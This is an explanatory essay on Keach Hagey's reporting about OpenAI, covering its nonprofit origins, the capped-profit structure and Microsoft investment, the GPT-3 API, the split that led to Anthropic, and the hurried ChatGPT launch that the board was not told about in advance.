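# Keach Hagey's account of ChatGPT's launch and OpenAI's commercial turn

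## Keach Hagey's reporting on OpenAI and how she did it

Keach Hagey is a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* and the author of *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory so that the pursuit of profit would not determine how a powerful technology was built. Seven years later it released ChatGPT, a conversational program that writes and answers questions, which became the fastest-growing consumer product of its time. Hagey's work since 2023 deals with how a nonprofit laboratory came to release such a product, and what happened in the process to the safety checks that were supposed to come before a release.

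On the broadcaster Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America, Hagey argued that OpenAI's founders set it up to counter the risks of AI but brought about what they feared by speeding AI up. ChatGPT started an arms race among technology companies, although OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles, had said it wanted to avoid one.

### A laboratory without owners

The fear of rogue AI was real in 2015. The Kirkus review of *The Optimist* highlights an anecdote about Musk from before OpenAI's founding. A man trying to build superintelligent AI told Musk that this was the most important thing in the world. Musk thought his plan to take people to Mars mattered more. The man replied that the plan was fine as long as a rogue AI didn't follow them there. Musk went quiet because he had never considered that.

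As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders. Its directors were responsible for its mission, controlled the organisation and could dismiss the chief executive, Altman. They kept that power after 2019, when OpenAI set up a capped-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money but limited their returns, and Microsoft began investing in it. Altman would say in public, "The board can fire me," and he called that important. The directors fired him in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

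Altman also used OpenAI's nonprofit form to recruit researchers and bring in Musk, a subject discussed when Hagey appeared on On with Kara Swisher's *Sam Altman, OpenAI and the Future of Artificial (General) Intelligence* (2025). But it left him with no shares to offer. Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies, and according to Hagey he used Y Combinator equity to help draw people to OpenAI. The Economist's review, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, recounts that some of his partners there saw a possible conflict of interest. So even in its first years, OpenAI was not fully independent of commerce.

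OpenAI's stated mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. AGI roughly means AI about as capable as a human across most tasks, though OpenAI's charter defines it as an autonomous system that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In practice the term has been used loosely. Fortune (2025) reported that co-founder Greg Brockman had come to describe AGI as a "continuous process" and a milestone rather than an end. "It moves," Hagey said of the definition in an interview that the podcast network TWiT wrote up (with AI drafting and human editing) as *The Optimist's Gambit*. The definition also mattered financially, because under the Microsoft deal in place at the time of that interview, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once AGI had arrived.

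"Safety" was no better defined. Hagey recalled Altman defining it as a world in which things are better with AI than they would have been without it. A director could hardly delay a product launch on that basis. Anyone who wanted the board to restrain the company first had to settle which risks would justify stepping in, which helps explain the later quarrels over release reviews.

### What OpenAI was selling

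The technology in Hagey's story is the large language model, a program that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the real word and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make that word slightly more likely next time. After a very large number of these adjustments, the program can write, answer questions and converse, producing its reply piece by piece. OpenAI's models are the GPT series, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is the type of neural network the models use.

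A company can sell the use of such a model without selling the model itself by offering an API, a paid connection that lets outside developers use the model in their own software. The developer's program sends text to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. The developer never gets a copy of the model, and OpenAI can close the connection.

That was the kind of business Hagey expected. She told the TWiT hosts that OpenAI had seemed to her to be making an enterprise product for Microsoft to sell, and that she had not foreseen a consumer company. Her admission is useful because a history written after ChatGPT can easily make the commercial turn look planned.

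### Five texts, 2023 to 2026

Hagey came to OpenAI from the media business. She had covered television companies and the struggle for control of Viacom, written a book about Viacom's owner, Sumner Redstone, and worked on the Facebook Files, the *Journal*'s prize-winning series on Facebook. Boards, money and personal loyalty were already her subjects. Her main writings on OpenAI are these:

- "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader", a profile with her colleague Berber Jin, came out in the *Journal* in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. It set Altman's warnings about AI beside his business of building it, and the book grew out of it.
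- In November 2023 she worked on the *Journal*'s reconstruction of Altman's firing, at a time when the directors' public explanation hardly went beyond the phrase that he had not been "consistently candid".
- "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", an excerpt from the book, ran in late March 2025. Its main addition was the part played by two of Altman's own senior executives, whose complaints lay behind the board's decision.
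- *The Optimist* followed on May 20, 2025. It carries the story back to Altman's childhood in St. Louis, his first company and his years at Y Combinator.
- "The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI", from March 2026, deals with the break between OpenAI and the people who left to found its rival Anthropic. Harvey (2026), in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, describes it as the most complete account so far of how that split began, and notes that Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies.

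### Her sources, and Altman's cooperation

Publisher's descriptions of *The Optimist* give different counts of the interviews Hagey did for the book. W. W. Norton, the publisher, gives "more than two hundred" on its British page, while another version of its description, reproduced by the Barcelona research institute InCom-UAB, gives more than 250. The two figures are compatible, but both come from sales copy and count interviews rather than people. It is safest to say that she did over two hundred interviews. Noor Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the March 2025 excerpt was based on dozens of interviews with insiders.

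Hagey printed much of what insiders told her without naming them, which is normal for reporting on a company's private quarrels but leaves readers unable to tell who the source was. For instance, the book relates what Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the board member Helen Toner about how Altman handled people. Either woman could have been the source, or somebody who heard about the conversation later. Shakeel Hashim, who reviewed the book in Transformer's *Book Review*, qualifies the claim with "supposedly". In *OpenAI #12*, a long commentary on the excerpt, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Murati was a source for it, but says he has no inside knowledge. If he is right, one of the people whose complaints led to the firing also shaped the fullest account of it. That wouldn't make the account false, but it would be a reason to look for documents. The excerpt does describe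 Murati's screenshots of Slack messages, which backed up many of the complaints.

Altman did not want the book. The columnist Ian Haworth quotes his objections in the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. Altman disliked "the warping of history that comes when one person gets imputed onto a company", thought it unfair to the other people who had done exceptional work, and considered a biography "a decade or two premature". He still talked to Hagey, who also had access to his family and friends. The Economist's reviewer says *The Optimist* could be called the authorised version but is no hagiography.

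Altman's objection deserves an answer, since he didn't build ChatGPT himself. Part of Hagey's answer is that OpenAI depended on his talent for persuasion. In her interviews he is above all a salesman and fundraiser who persuaded investors and scarce researchers to join him, and the laboratory needed many of both. The other part is that he behaved similarly at Loopt, the location-sharing company he started as a student. Senior managers there complained to the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true, and a dozen of the company's leaders later asked for a new chief executive. When people worried about privacy at Loopt, he discussed their concerns eagerly, presented the company as unusually safety-conscious and offered to help lawmakers write the rules. As Hashim notes, this is strikingly similar to OpenAI's lobbying. But a biographer who knows how the story turned out will notice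 the early episodes that fit, and a biography of one man reveals little about what OpenAI would have done under someone else. Any chief executive would have faced pressure from competition and the price of computing power.

Hagey also introduces the wider argument about AI through people. Haworth notes that the book turns at once to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time*, days before the *Journal* published its profile of Altman, that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone on Earth dies. The investor Peter Thiel mentored both Yudkowsky and Altman. Altman was not wholly hopeful either. Before OpenAI existed, he remarked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. People in the same circle, and even the same person, could fear the technology and be enthusiastic about building it. This doesn't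 settle whether the fears are justified, because a warning can be correct even if it helps to sell a product.

Hagey opens the excerpt at a dinner where Thiel warns Altman that the "safety people" will destroy OpenAI. Mowshowitz objects to this opening, though he otherwise considers the piece by far the best-researched account of the firing. He thinks the rest of it shows that the directors acted because Altman had misled them and mistreated staff, and he worries that people who stop reading early will mistake Thiel's theory for Hagey's conclusion. Keen, summarizing his interview with Hagey, attributes the firing largely to tension between safety advocates and commercial interests, which suggests that the worry is fair.

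### The reviews and Karen Hao's rival book

Critics in the large publications liked *The Optimist*. Book Marks, whose editors grade other people's reviews, lists four raves and one positive review. Tim Wu, in the *New York Times Book Review*, found the book excellent and deeply reported, and admired how it shows Altman outmanoeuvring Musk, turning Musk's fear of AI into large sums of money while slowly taking control of OpenAI. James Ball, in the *Guardian*, called it a "profoundly human" story about an enigmatic man who seems to mean well but whom others regularly accuse of manipulation. Kirkus gave it a starred review and praised its mixture of biography, financial reporting and futurology. Benjamin Wallace-Wells of the *New Yorker* was less enthusiastic. He thought it more conventional than Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* but "quite compelling", which Norton's page shortens to "Compelling...".

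The harsher criticism came from smaller outlets. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about the dangers of AI, wrote on his blog that the book bored him. In *On Sam Altman*, Haggstrom (2025) complains that Altman and the supporting characters stay opaque and distant throughout, and that people who had followed the field would learn little from the chapters on OpenAI. His most serious point concerns extinction. In 2023 Altman spoke openly of "lights out for all of us" and signed a public letter on the risk, but after the firing he went nearly silent on the subject. Häggström could not tell from the book whether Altman had seen new evidence or decided that such talk was bad for business. That is a gap for anyone who wants to know whether selling AI changed what OpenAI's leaders believed about its dangers or only what they said. Haworth's objection is milder. He finds the book excellently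 researched, but it still reads to him as an enlarged newspaper profile that came too soon.

Hao's *Empire of AI* came out on the same day as Hagey's book and tells much of the same story. Hagey wants to explain Altman and, through him, OpenAI. Hao, who began covering OpenAI in 2019, argues against the way the whole industry develops AI. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she compares its companies to colonial empires, each driven by a fusion of capitalism and ideology. She therefore covers subjects less relevant to Hagey's story, such as the workers in Kenya who suffered psychological harm from labelling toxic text for OpenAI's filters. OpenAI kept her at arm's length, and the Economist reviewer thinks this made her book sharper.

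Hagey had Altman's cooperation and Hao worked without OpenAI's, but their accounts agree closely on the facts. Hashim, who prefers Hagey's book and finds Hao's arguments scattered and often weak, writes in Transformer that Hao corroborates virtually everything in *The Optimist*. This is the best evidence for Hagey's reliability, though OpenAI's leadership was a small group and some of the same people may have talked to both reporters. The investigative reporter Ronan Farrow, who has since looked into Altman's honesty himself, praised both women's work in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, but said that a definitive understanding had still been missing.

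They differ in how much benefit of the doubt they give Altman. The Economist's reviewer thinks Hagey explains away some of his conduct as a dislike of conflict and a Silicon Valley habit of moving fast. Some of that defence comes from her sources. A Y Combinator partner called Altman moral but "conflict avoidant", and said he sometimes moves so quickly that he "breaks trust". Hashim considers her portrait damning on the whole, but says she is too quick to give Altman the last word when she describes how OpenAI used secrecy agreements and the threat of taking away equity to keep departing employees quiet. Hao treats the same episode as another case of Altman lying.

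## The Microsoft deal, the GPT-3 API and the departure of Anthropic's founders, 2018 to 2020

In their 2023 profile of Altman, Hagey and Jin explain OpenAI's turn to commerce as a chain of events. Language models needed more computing power than donations could buy, Elon Musk left in early 2018, and Altman then created a company that could take investors' money.

Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reports that the computing for a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2 cost an estimated several million dollars, and that OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Rivals such as Google had their own cloud businesses and didn't have to pay market rates for server time. Kahn describes OpenAI as having a $1 billion endowment from wealthy backers, but much of that was probably only ever pledged.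 Musk was the biggest initial donor, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, his own lawyer put his donations at $38 million.

The order of events is less neat than the profile suggests. Michigan Public (2026) reports that by 2017 the founders were already convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. OpenAI didn't publish its first GPT model until 2018, so language models can't have been the original reason for the for-profit arm, although they made the need for it much greater.

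When Musk left, OpenAI said that Tesla, his car company, was becoming more interested in AI, which gave him a conflict of interest. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* says he left after failing to persuade the other leaders either to merge OpenAI with Tesla or to create a for-profit company under his leadership. In neither account did he leave because he objected to profit as such. He later sued, saying that Altman "stole a charity". In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to bring the case, which did not settle whether OpenAI's commercial turn had betrayed its original purpose.

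### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit arm, OpenAI LP. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and supercomputers, and no existing legal form seemed to suit both investors and the mission. Each investor would negotiate a maximum return, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Hagey and Jin put the caps at 7 to 100 times the investment.

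If an investor puts in $10 million with returns capped at 100 times that amount, the cap takes effect only after the investment has returned $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out using the same sum. If the investment returns $1.5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $500 million. With a cap of 7 times, the investor would keep $70 million and the nonprofit would get $1.43 billion. If the investment returns only $60 million, the investor keeps all of it under either cap.

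So the cap would limit investors' profits only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. OpenAI expected to, arguing that AGI would be worth many times the cap. Until then, its investors had the same reason as any others to want products and sales. The nonprofit board was the protection against that pressure. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

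OpenAI also wrote that its daily work would not change. It would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to produce a return only after it had built safe AGI. It kept to this plan for fifteen months. The cap on returns lasted until 2025, when OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* (2025) reports that the nonprofit holds 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft holds 27 percent, with no limit on returns.

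### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so some of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft held a "significant but not majority" stake and could claim a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it hadn't done so. OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's profits.

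Accounts of the licensing terms differ. Hagey and Jin write that Microsoft got the sole right to license OpenAI's technology, while OpenAI (2019) called Microsoft its "preferred partner" for commercializing technology short of AGI. Brockman added that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to. These descriptions are compatible if Microsoft was the only company that could obtain a model for its own products and OpenAI could still decide which models to hand over. The profile's wording makes Microsoft's position sound stronger than Brockman's does, but Brockman was defending the deal and had reason to play that position down.

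Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* adds an account of how OpenAI won Microsoft over. Bill Gates was the holdout. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them, so neither the Dota 2 programs nor a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube impressed him. In April 2019 a group of researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. The demonstration persuaded him just enough, and so helped bring in the money that language models were using up.

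Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended OpenAI's pace in the profile by arguing that speed is an ethical matter. The usual reasoning is that delay can also do harm. If AI can help doctors or teach children, people go without that help while a laboratory waits, and a less careful competitor may release something first. Hoffman was not neutral, since he sat on the nonprofit's board when the capped-profit arm began and his charitable foundation had invested in it. His argument also depends on how much harm an early release would do, which was what worried his opponents.

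Those opponents gathered around Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who had come from Google in 2016 and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the profile, his group feared that Microsoft would sell products based on OpenAI's technology before anyone had tested it enough for safety. In the chapter *Gods and Demons* of *Empire of AI*, Hao adds that Amodei thought Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal, and found this alarming in someone whose decisions might affect the fate of humanity. In May 2021, the *Financial Times* had already reported, citing two people familiar with the split, that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment. Matuschak quotes the passage in *Anthropic AI*.

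### Selling access to GPT-3

When OpenAI announced the Microsoft deal, it wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but "would mean changing our focus". Less than eleven months later, in June 2020, it released a product, an API that gave access to a family of models headed by GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), over 100 times as many as GPT-2.

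The API had begun early that year as an internal tool that let more staff try the large models. Some employees soon realized that it might be good enough to sell and that a product would please Microsoft.

To get a translation from GPT-3, for example, a customer could write "sea otter" followed by its French name, then "cheese", and the model would supply "fromage". One interface could so serve many businesses without a new program for each task. Customers could also train the model further on their own examples.

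Early users of the GPT-3 API included the search company Algolia, the study service Quizlet, Reddit, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that OpenAI began with a free two-month trial by invitation. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications. That month it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

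OpenAI had held back GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for disinformation, and now it was selling a much stronger model. It argued that offering the API was safer than publishing the model, because it would permanently lose control of a published model. Every application had to pass a review before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use it, how risky it was, what its developer would do about misuse and how open-ended it was. An application that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject was harder to approve than one with a narrow topic, a length limit or a person checking the results. OpenAI said it would end access if the API was used for harassment, spam, radicalization or deception.

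These controls were real but had a gap. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley student without access to GPT-3, found a doctoral student willing to run his prompts. For about two weeks he posted self-help articles by GPT-3 as if a person had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and he stopped when he chose to. The text of a harmless blog post does not show that its publisher is deceiving readers about who wrote it. Banning a kind of use would also be harder once customers had built businesses on it, because OpenAI would lose money and goodwill.

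People inside OpenAI disagreed about whether outsiders should have the model so soon. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to make its language models bigger as fast as possible but not release them immediately. The team behind GPT-3 delayed its paper by some months and published it in May 2020 without a company blog post, partly to avoid attracting attention. Then the API's first users began sharing what GPT-3 could do, and public interest rose sharply in July. According to Hao, the launch helped convince DeepMind, a rival laboratory, to put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Facebook pressed their managers to do the same, mostly without success until ChatGPT came out.

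The API's defenders answered that OpenAI needed the revenue and, as the company said, would learn from customers which problems arise in real use. Porr's experiment partly supports them, since few people would have predicted self-help blogs as the test case. But competitors also learned from what customers did, and OpenAI could not undo that by closing an account.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

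At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI and went on to found Anthropic. Hagey has explained their departure twice. In the 2023 profile, she and Jin stress safety and commerce, above all the worry about Microsoft. In *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, from March 2026, she still gives safety as a reason, but she spends most of the article on power and credit and doesn't mention Microsoft.

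Some of the quarrels Hagey describes were about principle. In 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting. The same year Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed, and between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 employees lost their jobs. Amodei found this needlessly cruel. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei later learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

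Other disputes were about who would run the most promising research. Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT models, and Daniela Amodei led the language project with him. When Brockman wanted to join, she offered to step down as its head rather than let him in. Dario told a staff meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford, and Altman reluctantly kept Brockman out. Dario also resented getting too little recognition. He was angry that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, which he learned only because Brockman had asked him to check a slide. In November 2019 Altman made Dario a vice president and promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman told the board that in return Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

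The truce lasted a few months. Altman then accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called in the executive, who had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman's review accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her own way. Altman had read it beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and at one point Brockman offered to withdraw it.

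Late that year Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A "public good" company does safety research and deals with the technology's dangers and opportunities. He wrote that the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

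The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* (2026) treats the new material as adding to the safety explanation, and the two accounts don't contradict each other on any fact. Even the memo is about commerce. The fight over the language project was hardly petty if its leaders would influence how OpenAI built its strongest models. But the article makes it harder to believe that more safety testing alone would have kept Amodei at OpenAI. His demand to report to the board could have been a safety measure, since it would have given him a way around Altman. His refusal to work with Brockman looks more personal. Hagey's sources came from both companies while the two were competing to go public, so each side had an interest in making the other look petty or dishonest.

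Amodei's own explanation for leaving has become more critical of OpenAI's leadership over time. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he described a group who trusted each other and believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that they needed something besides scale to give them good values. He didn't criticize Altman there. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he says he left because he no longer trusted the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the key decisions about safety studies and release. This later explanation fits Hagey's 2026 account better than the earlier one, though Amodei was by then running a direct competitor.

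Altman told a panel in July 2021 that "safe AI systems require iterative deployment". He did not believe that anyone could build a very powerful AI in isolation, make certain it was safe and only then launch it. He thought developers had to release systems in steps, while keeping the ability to pull them back. The API allowed both, so Altman saw it as part of making AI safe, while to Amodei's group it looked like commerce getting ahead of safety.

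### The case against Anthropic's founders

Some critics in the AI safety movement reject the idea that those who left were the cautious ones. Amodei and several future colleagues at Anthropic had done more than almost anyone to make language models bigger. Hao writes that Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Other researchers at OpenAI preferred to scale up more gradually. In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, all later founders of Anthropic, helped to write a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. The paper was useful science, and competitors could also learn from it where to spend their money.

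Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, so that their feedback could guide it. He also thought that if OpenAI got far enough ahead, it could take its time over safety before releasing anything. His circle believed that someone else would soon build such models anyway. Hao disputes this because no other company, even in Silicon Valley, put comparable sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. She can't prove what would have happened without OpenAI, but the slow response of Google's leaders to GPT-3 supports her view.

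The plan to build quickly and release slowly had a more practical weakness, because it required control over releases, which Amodei did not have at OpenAI. Hao notes that scaling laws and training models on people's ratings of their answers both began as safety projects and later helped make OpenAI's products successful. At Anthropic, the founders could decide for themselves when to release a product, and in 2022 they held back a chatbot they had built.

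## The release of ChatGPT and the rush to sell it, 2022 to early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3 that outside developers had been using through the API since March. OpenAI had originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, a better model that it had finished training in about August.

Altman gave his fullest account of the choice in 2025 to the business analyst Ben Thompson, in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before it sold access to GPT-3, but thought its models were too weak. Then it noticed developers chatting with the models in the Playground, a web page meant for testing them. By the autumn of 2022 the staff had got used to GPT-4, no longer thought much of GPT-3.5, and feared that nobody would care about a chatbot built on it. Altman and a few others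 worried instead that if GPT-4 and a chat interface arrived together, people who had seen neither would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell from a written conversation whether the other party is human. He wanted to release the interface first, with GPT-3.5. Most of his colleagues didn't, but he made the decision himself to go ahead.

That fits the case he had made in 2021 for releasing AI in steps. Greg Brockman's version sounds much less deliberate. He told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that test users hadn't taken to the chatbot because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions, found that it lacked the data to train them, and released the general one almost as a "Hail Mary". Brockman doubted that it would work. His account is more credible because he gave it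 within two months of the launch, when ChatGPT's success already allowed him to tell a more flattering story.

### What was new in ChatGPT

A model trained only to predict the next word doesn't necessarily answer a question. If someone types "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with more quiz questions, as text on the internet often does. OpenAI dealt with this through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Then it produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second program learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusts the model so that its answers get higher scores from that program.

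OpenAI had already used this method on InstructGPT, a model it sold through the API. For ChatGPT, it applied the method to conversations so that users could ask follow-up questions or correct misunderstandings. According to Kahn, the team that began the work in early 2022 chose a chatbot partly because dialogue would give the model constant feedback.

So the tuning for dialogue and the way people got access were new, but the underlying model and the training method were not. Anyone could open a free account and type, without writing software or knowing how to phrase a request so that GPT-3 would complete it usefully. The product was visibly unfinished. It gave made-up answers, could not cite its sources, and had almost no information about events after 2021. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Liam Fedus, OpenAI's head of post-training, said in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future —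 of ChatGPT* (2024).

### Why it came out in November

OpenAI called the release a "low-key research preview". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who later joined its board, described it as a research project to learn how useful the models were in conversation. Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026), a summary of an interview with Nick Turley, who runs the product, says it was planned as a one-month demonstration. This explains why OpenAI was content to release something so rough, but not why the staff had to hurry.

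A Reuters investigation, published as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), offers a reason for the timing of ChatGPT's launch. Four people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 rumours reached the company that Anthropic, the rival founded by its former employees, was working on a chatbot. Altman then told staff to hurry out a competing product. One of the four described a sudden feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks". By Brockman's account a chatbot had already been in testing for months, so Altman must have been ordering a quick release, not a product built from nothing.

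The podcast series The Last Invention had told much the same story eight months earlier. In *Speedrun*, Mills, Warner and colleagues (2025) add a motive that fits the low expectations. OpenAI's executives wanted the technology world, though not necessarily the public, to know that they had been first, because OpenAI would look like the imitator if Anthropic's chatbot appeared before theirs.

Hagey and Karen Hao were among the people interviewed for that episode. It credits them by name with the claim that the team did not expect a big public splash, but not with the rumour about Anthropic, which it introduces with the word "allegedly". Hagey therefore supports the account of a modest release whose success surprised its makers, while the evidence that Anthropic set the date comes mainly from Reuters.

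That evidence is fairly good, even though all four sources are anonymous and spoke while the two companies were competing to go public first. A version of the explanation was in print long before that competition. According to a February 2023 press report, which the programmer Simon Willison discussed in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an AI Arms Race*, OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies.

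Altman doesn't mention Anthropic in his account to Thompson. He says OpenAI still expected to launch GPT-4 in January, so the chatbot had to come out before the holidays. He thinks OpenAI made the decision shortly after Thanksgiving, which was on November 24 and would have left less than a week. He is openly vague about the dates, though, and may be thinking of the day he came back from a break to find the launch ready. The two accounts can both be true, since OpenAI could have chosen the model to separate the chat interface from GPT-4 and rushed the launch because of a rumour about a competitor.

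On another occasion Altman said he had expected somebody else to build the product. Developers had had access to the model for most of a year. He believed people wanted to use it through dialogue, and OpenAI kept telling its customers this. When nobody quite did it, OpenAI built it itself. This explanation is odd, because OpenAI's reviewers were reluctant to approve open-ended applications such as a general chatbot. Developers may have lacked the idea, but they also had reason to think OpenAI would turn them down.

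The remaining possible motive for the release is money. Kahn points out that OpenAI was in the middle of a large fundraising round when ChatGPT appeared, and that a cynic might connect the two. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence. Nobody has produced evidence against that, and a company trying to impress investors would probably have prepared a bigger launch.

### A launch that many employees missed

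OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman. Staff had planned to call it "Chat with GPT 3.5", but Altman rejected that name when he heard it, and they settled on "ChatGPT" within a day or so of the release.

The best-known details of the launch come from a November 2023 article in the *Atlantic*; Willison (2023) posted the relevant paragraph. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realize the launch had happened. Others had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Employees later turned the phrase "low-key research preview" into laptop stickers.

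The *Atlantic* attributed the bets to one employee, though retellings tend to treat them as common knowledge. Mills and colleagues repeat the figure with small changes, saying that the bets were about the first weekend and that OpenAI set up its servers for 100,000 users. Their version doesn't independently confirm the *Atlantic*'s, because Hao co-wrote the article and was also interviewed for the podcast. These details don't come from Hagey, but her remarks about the team's low expectations agree with them.

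The point about safety staff shows that OpenAI didn't treat the launch as something everyone working on safety needed to know about, but it doesn't show that nobody had checked the product. OpenAI argued that the checking had been done on a model already in use, and Andrew Mayne, a former employee, called ChatGPT a "much more aligned" version of that model.

### What the directors knew

OpenAI did not tell its board about ChatGPT before the launch either, according to Hagey's excerpt from *The Optimist*. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the launch, had told a podcast a year before the excerpt appeared, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). "The board" must mean the outside directors here, because Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were also directors.

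Toner repeated the claim under oath in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. She said she found out from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. Zilis is a weaker witness than Toner because, as *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) notes, she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But both women say the board was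 not told in advance, and OpenAI has never denied it.

OpenAI has responded that there was little to tell. Taylor, who became chair after Altman's firing, told Toner's interviewer that he was disappointed Toner kept revisiting these issues. In a letter to the *Economist*, he and Summers wrote that ChatGPT used a model that had been available for more than eight months. Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection of events, but he offered context on this point without denying it. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes him as saying that nobody expected what happened, and that he had "of course talked a lot with our board" about a plan for releasing the models gradually.

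It is unclear whether releasing an existing model required notice to the board. The same evaluation argues that Toner's example would show misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or an expectation that the board had set, and nobody has made one public. It adds that the complaint sounds so damning because of ChatGPT's later success, which neither Altman nor the directors had foreseen. Zvi Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic of Altman, largely agrees about this incident. In *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, he writes that a company should tell its board about new products, even research previews, but he considers this lapse minor on its own and significant as part of a pattern.

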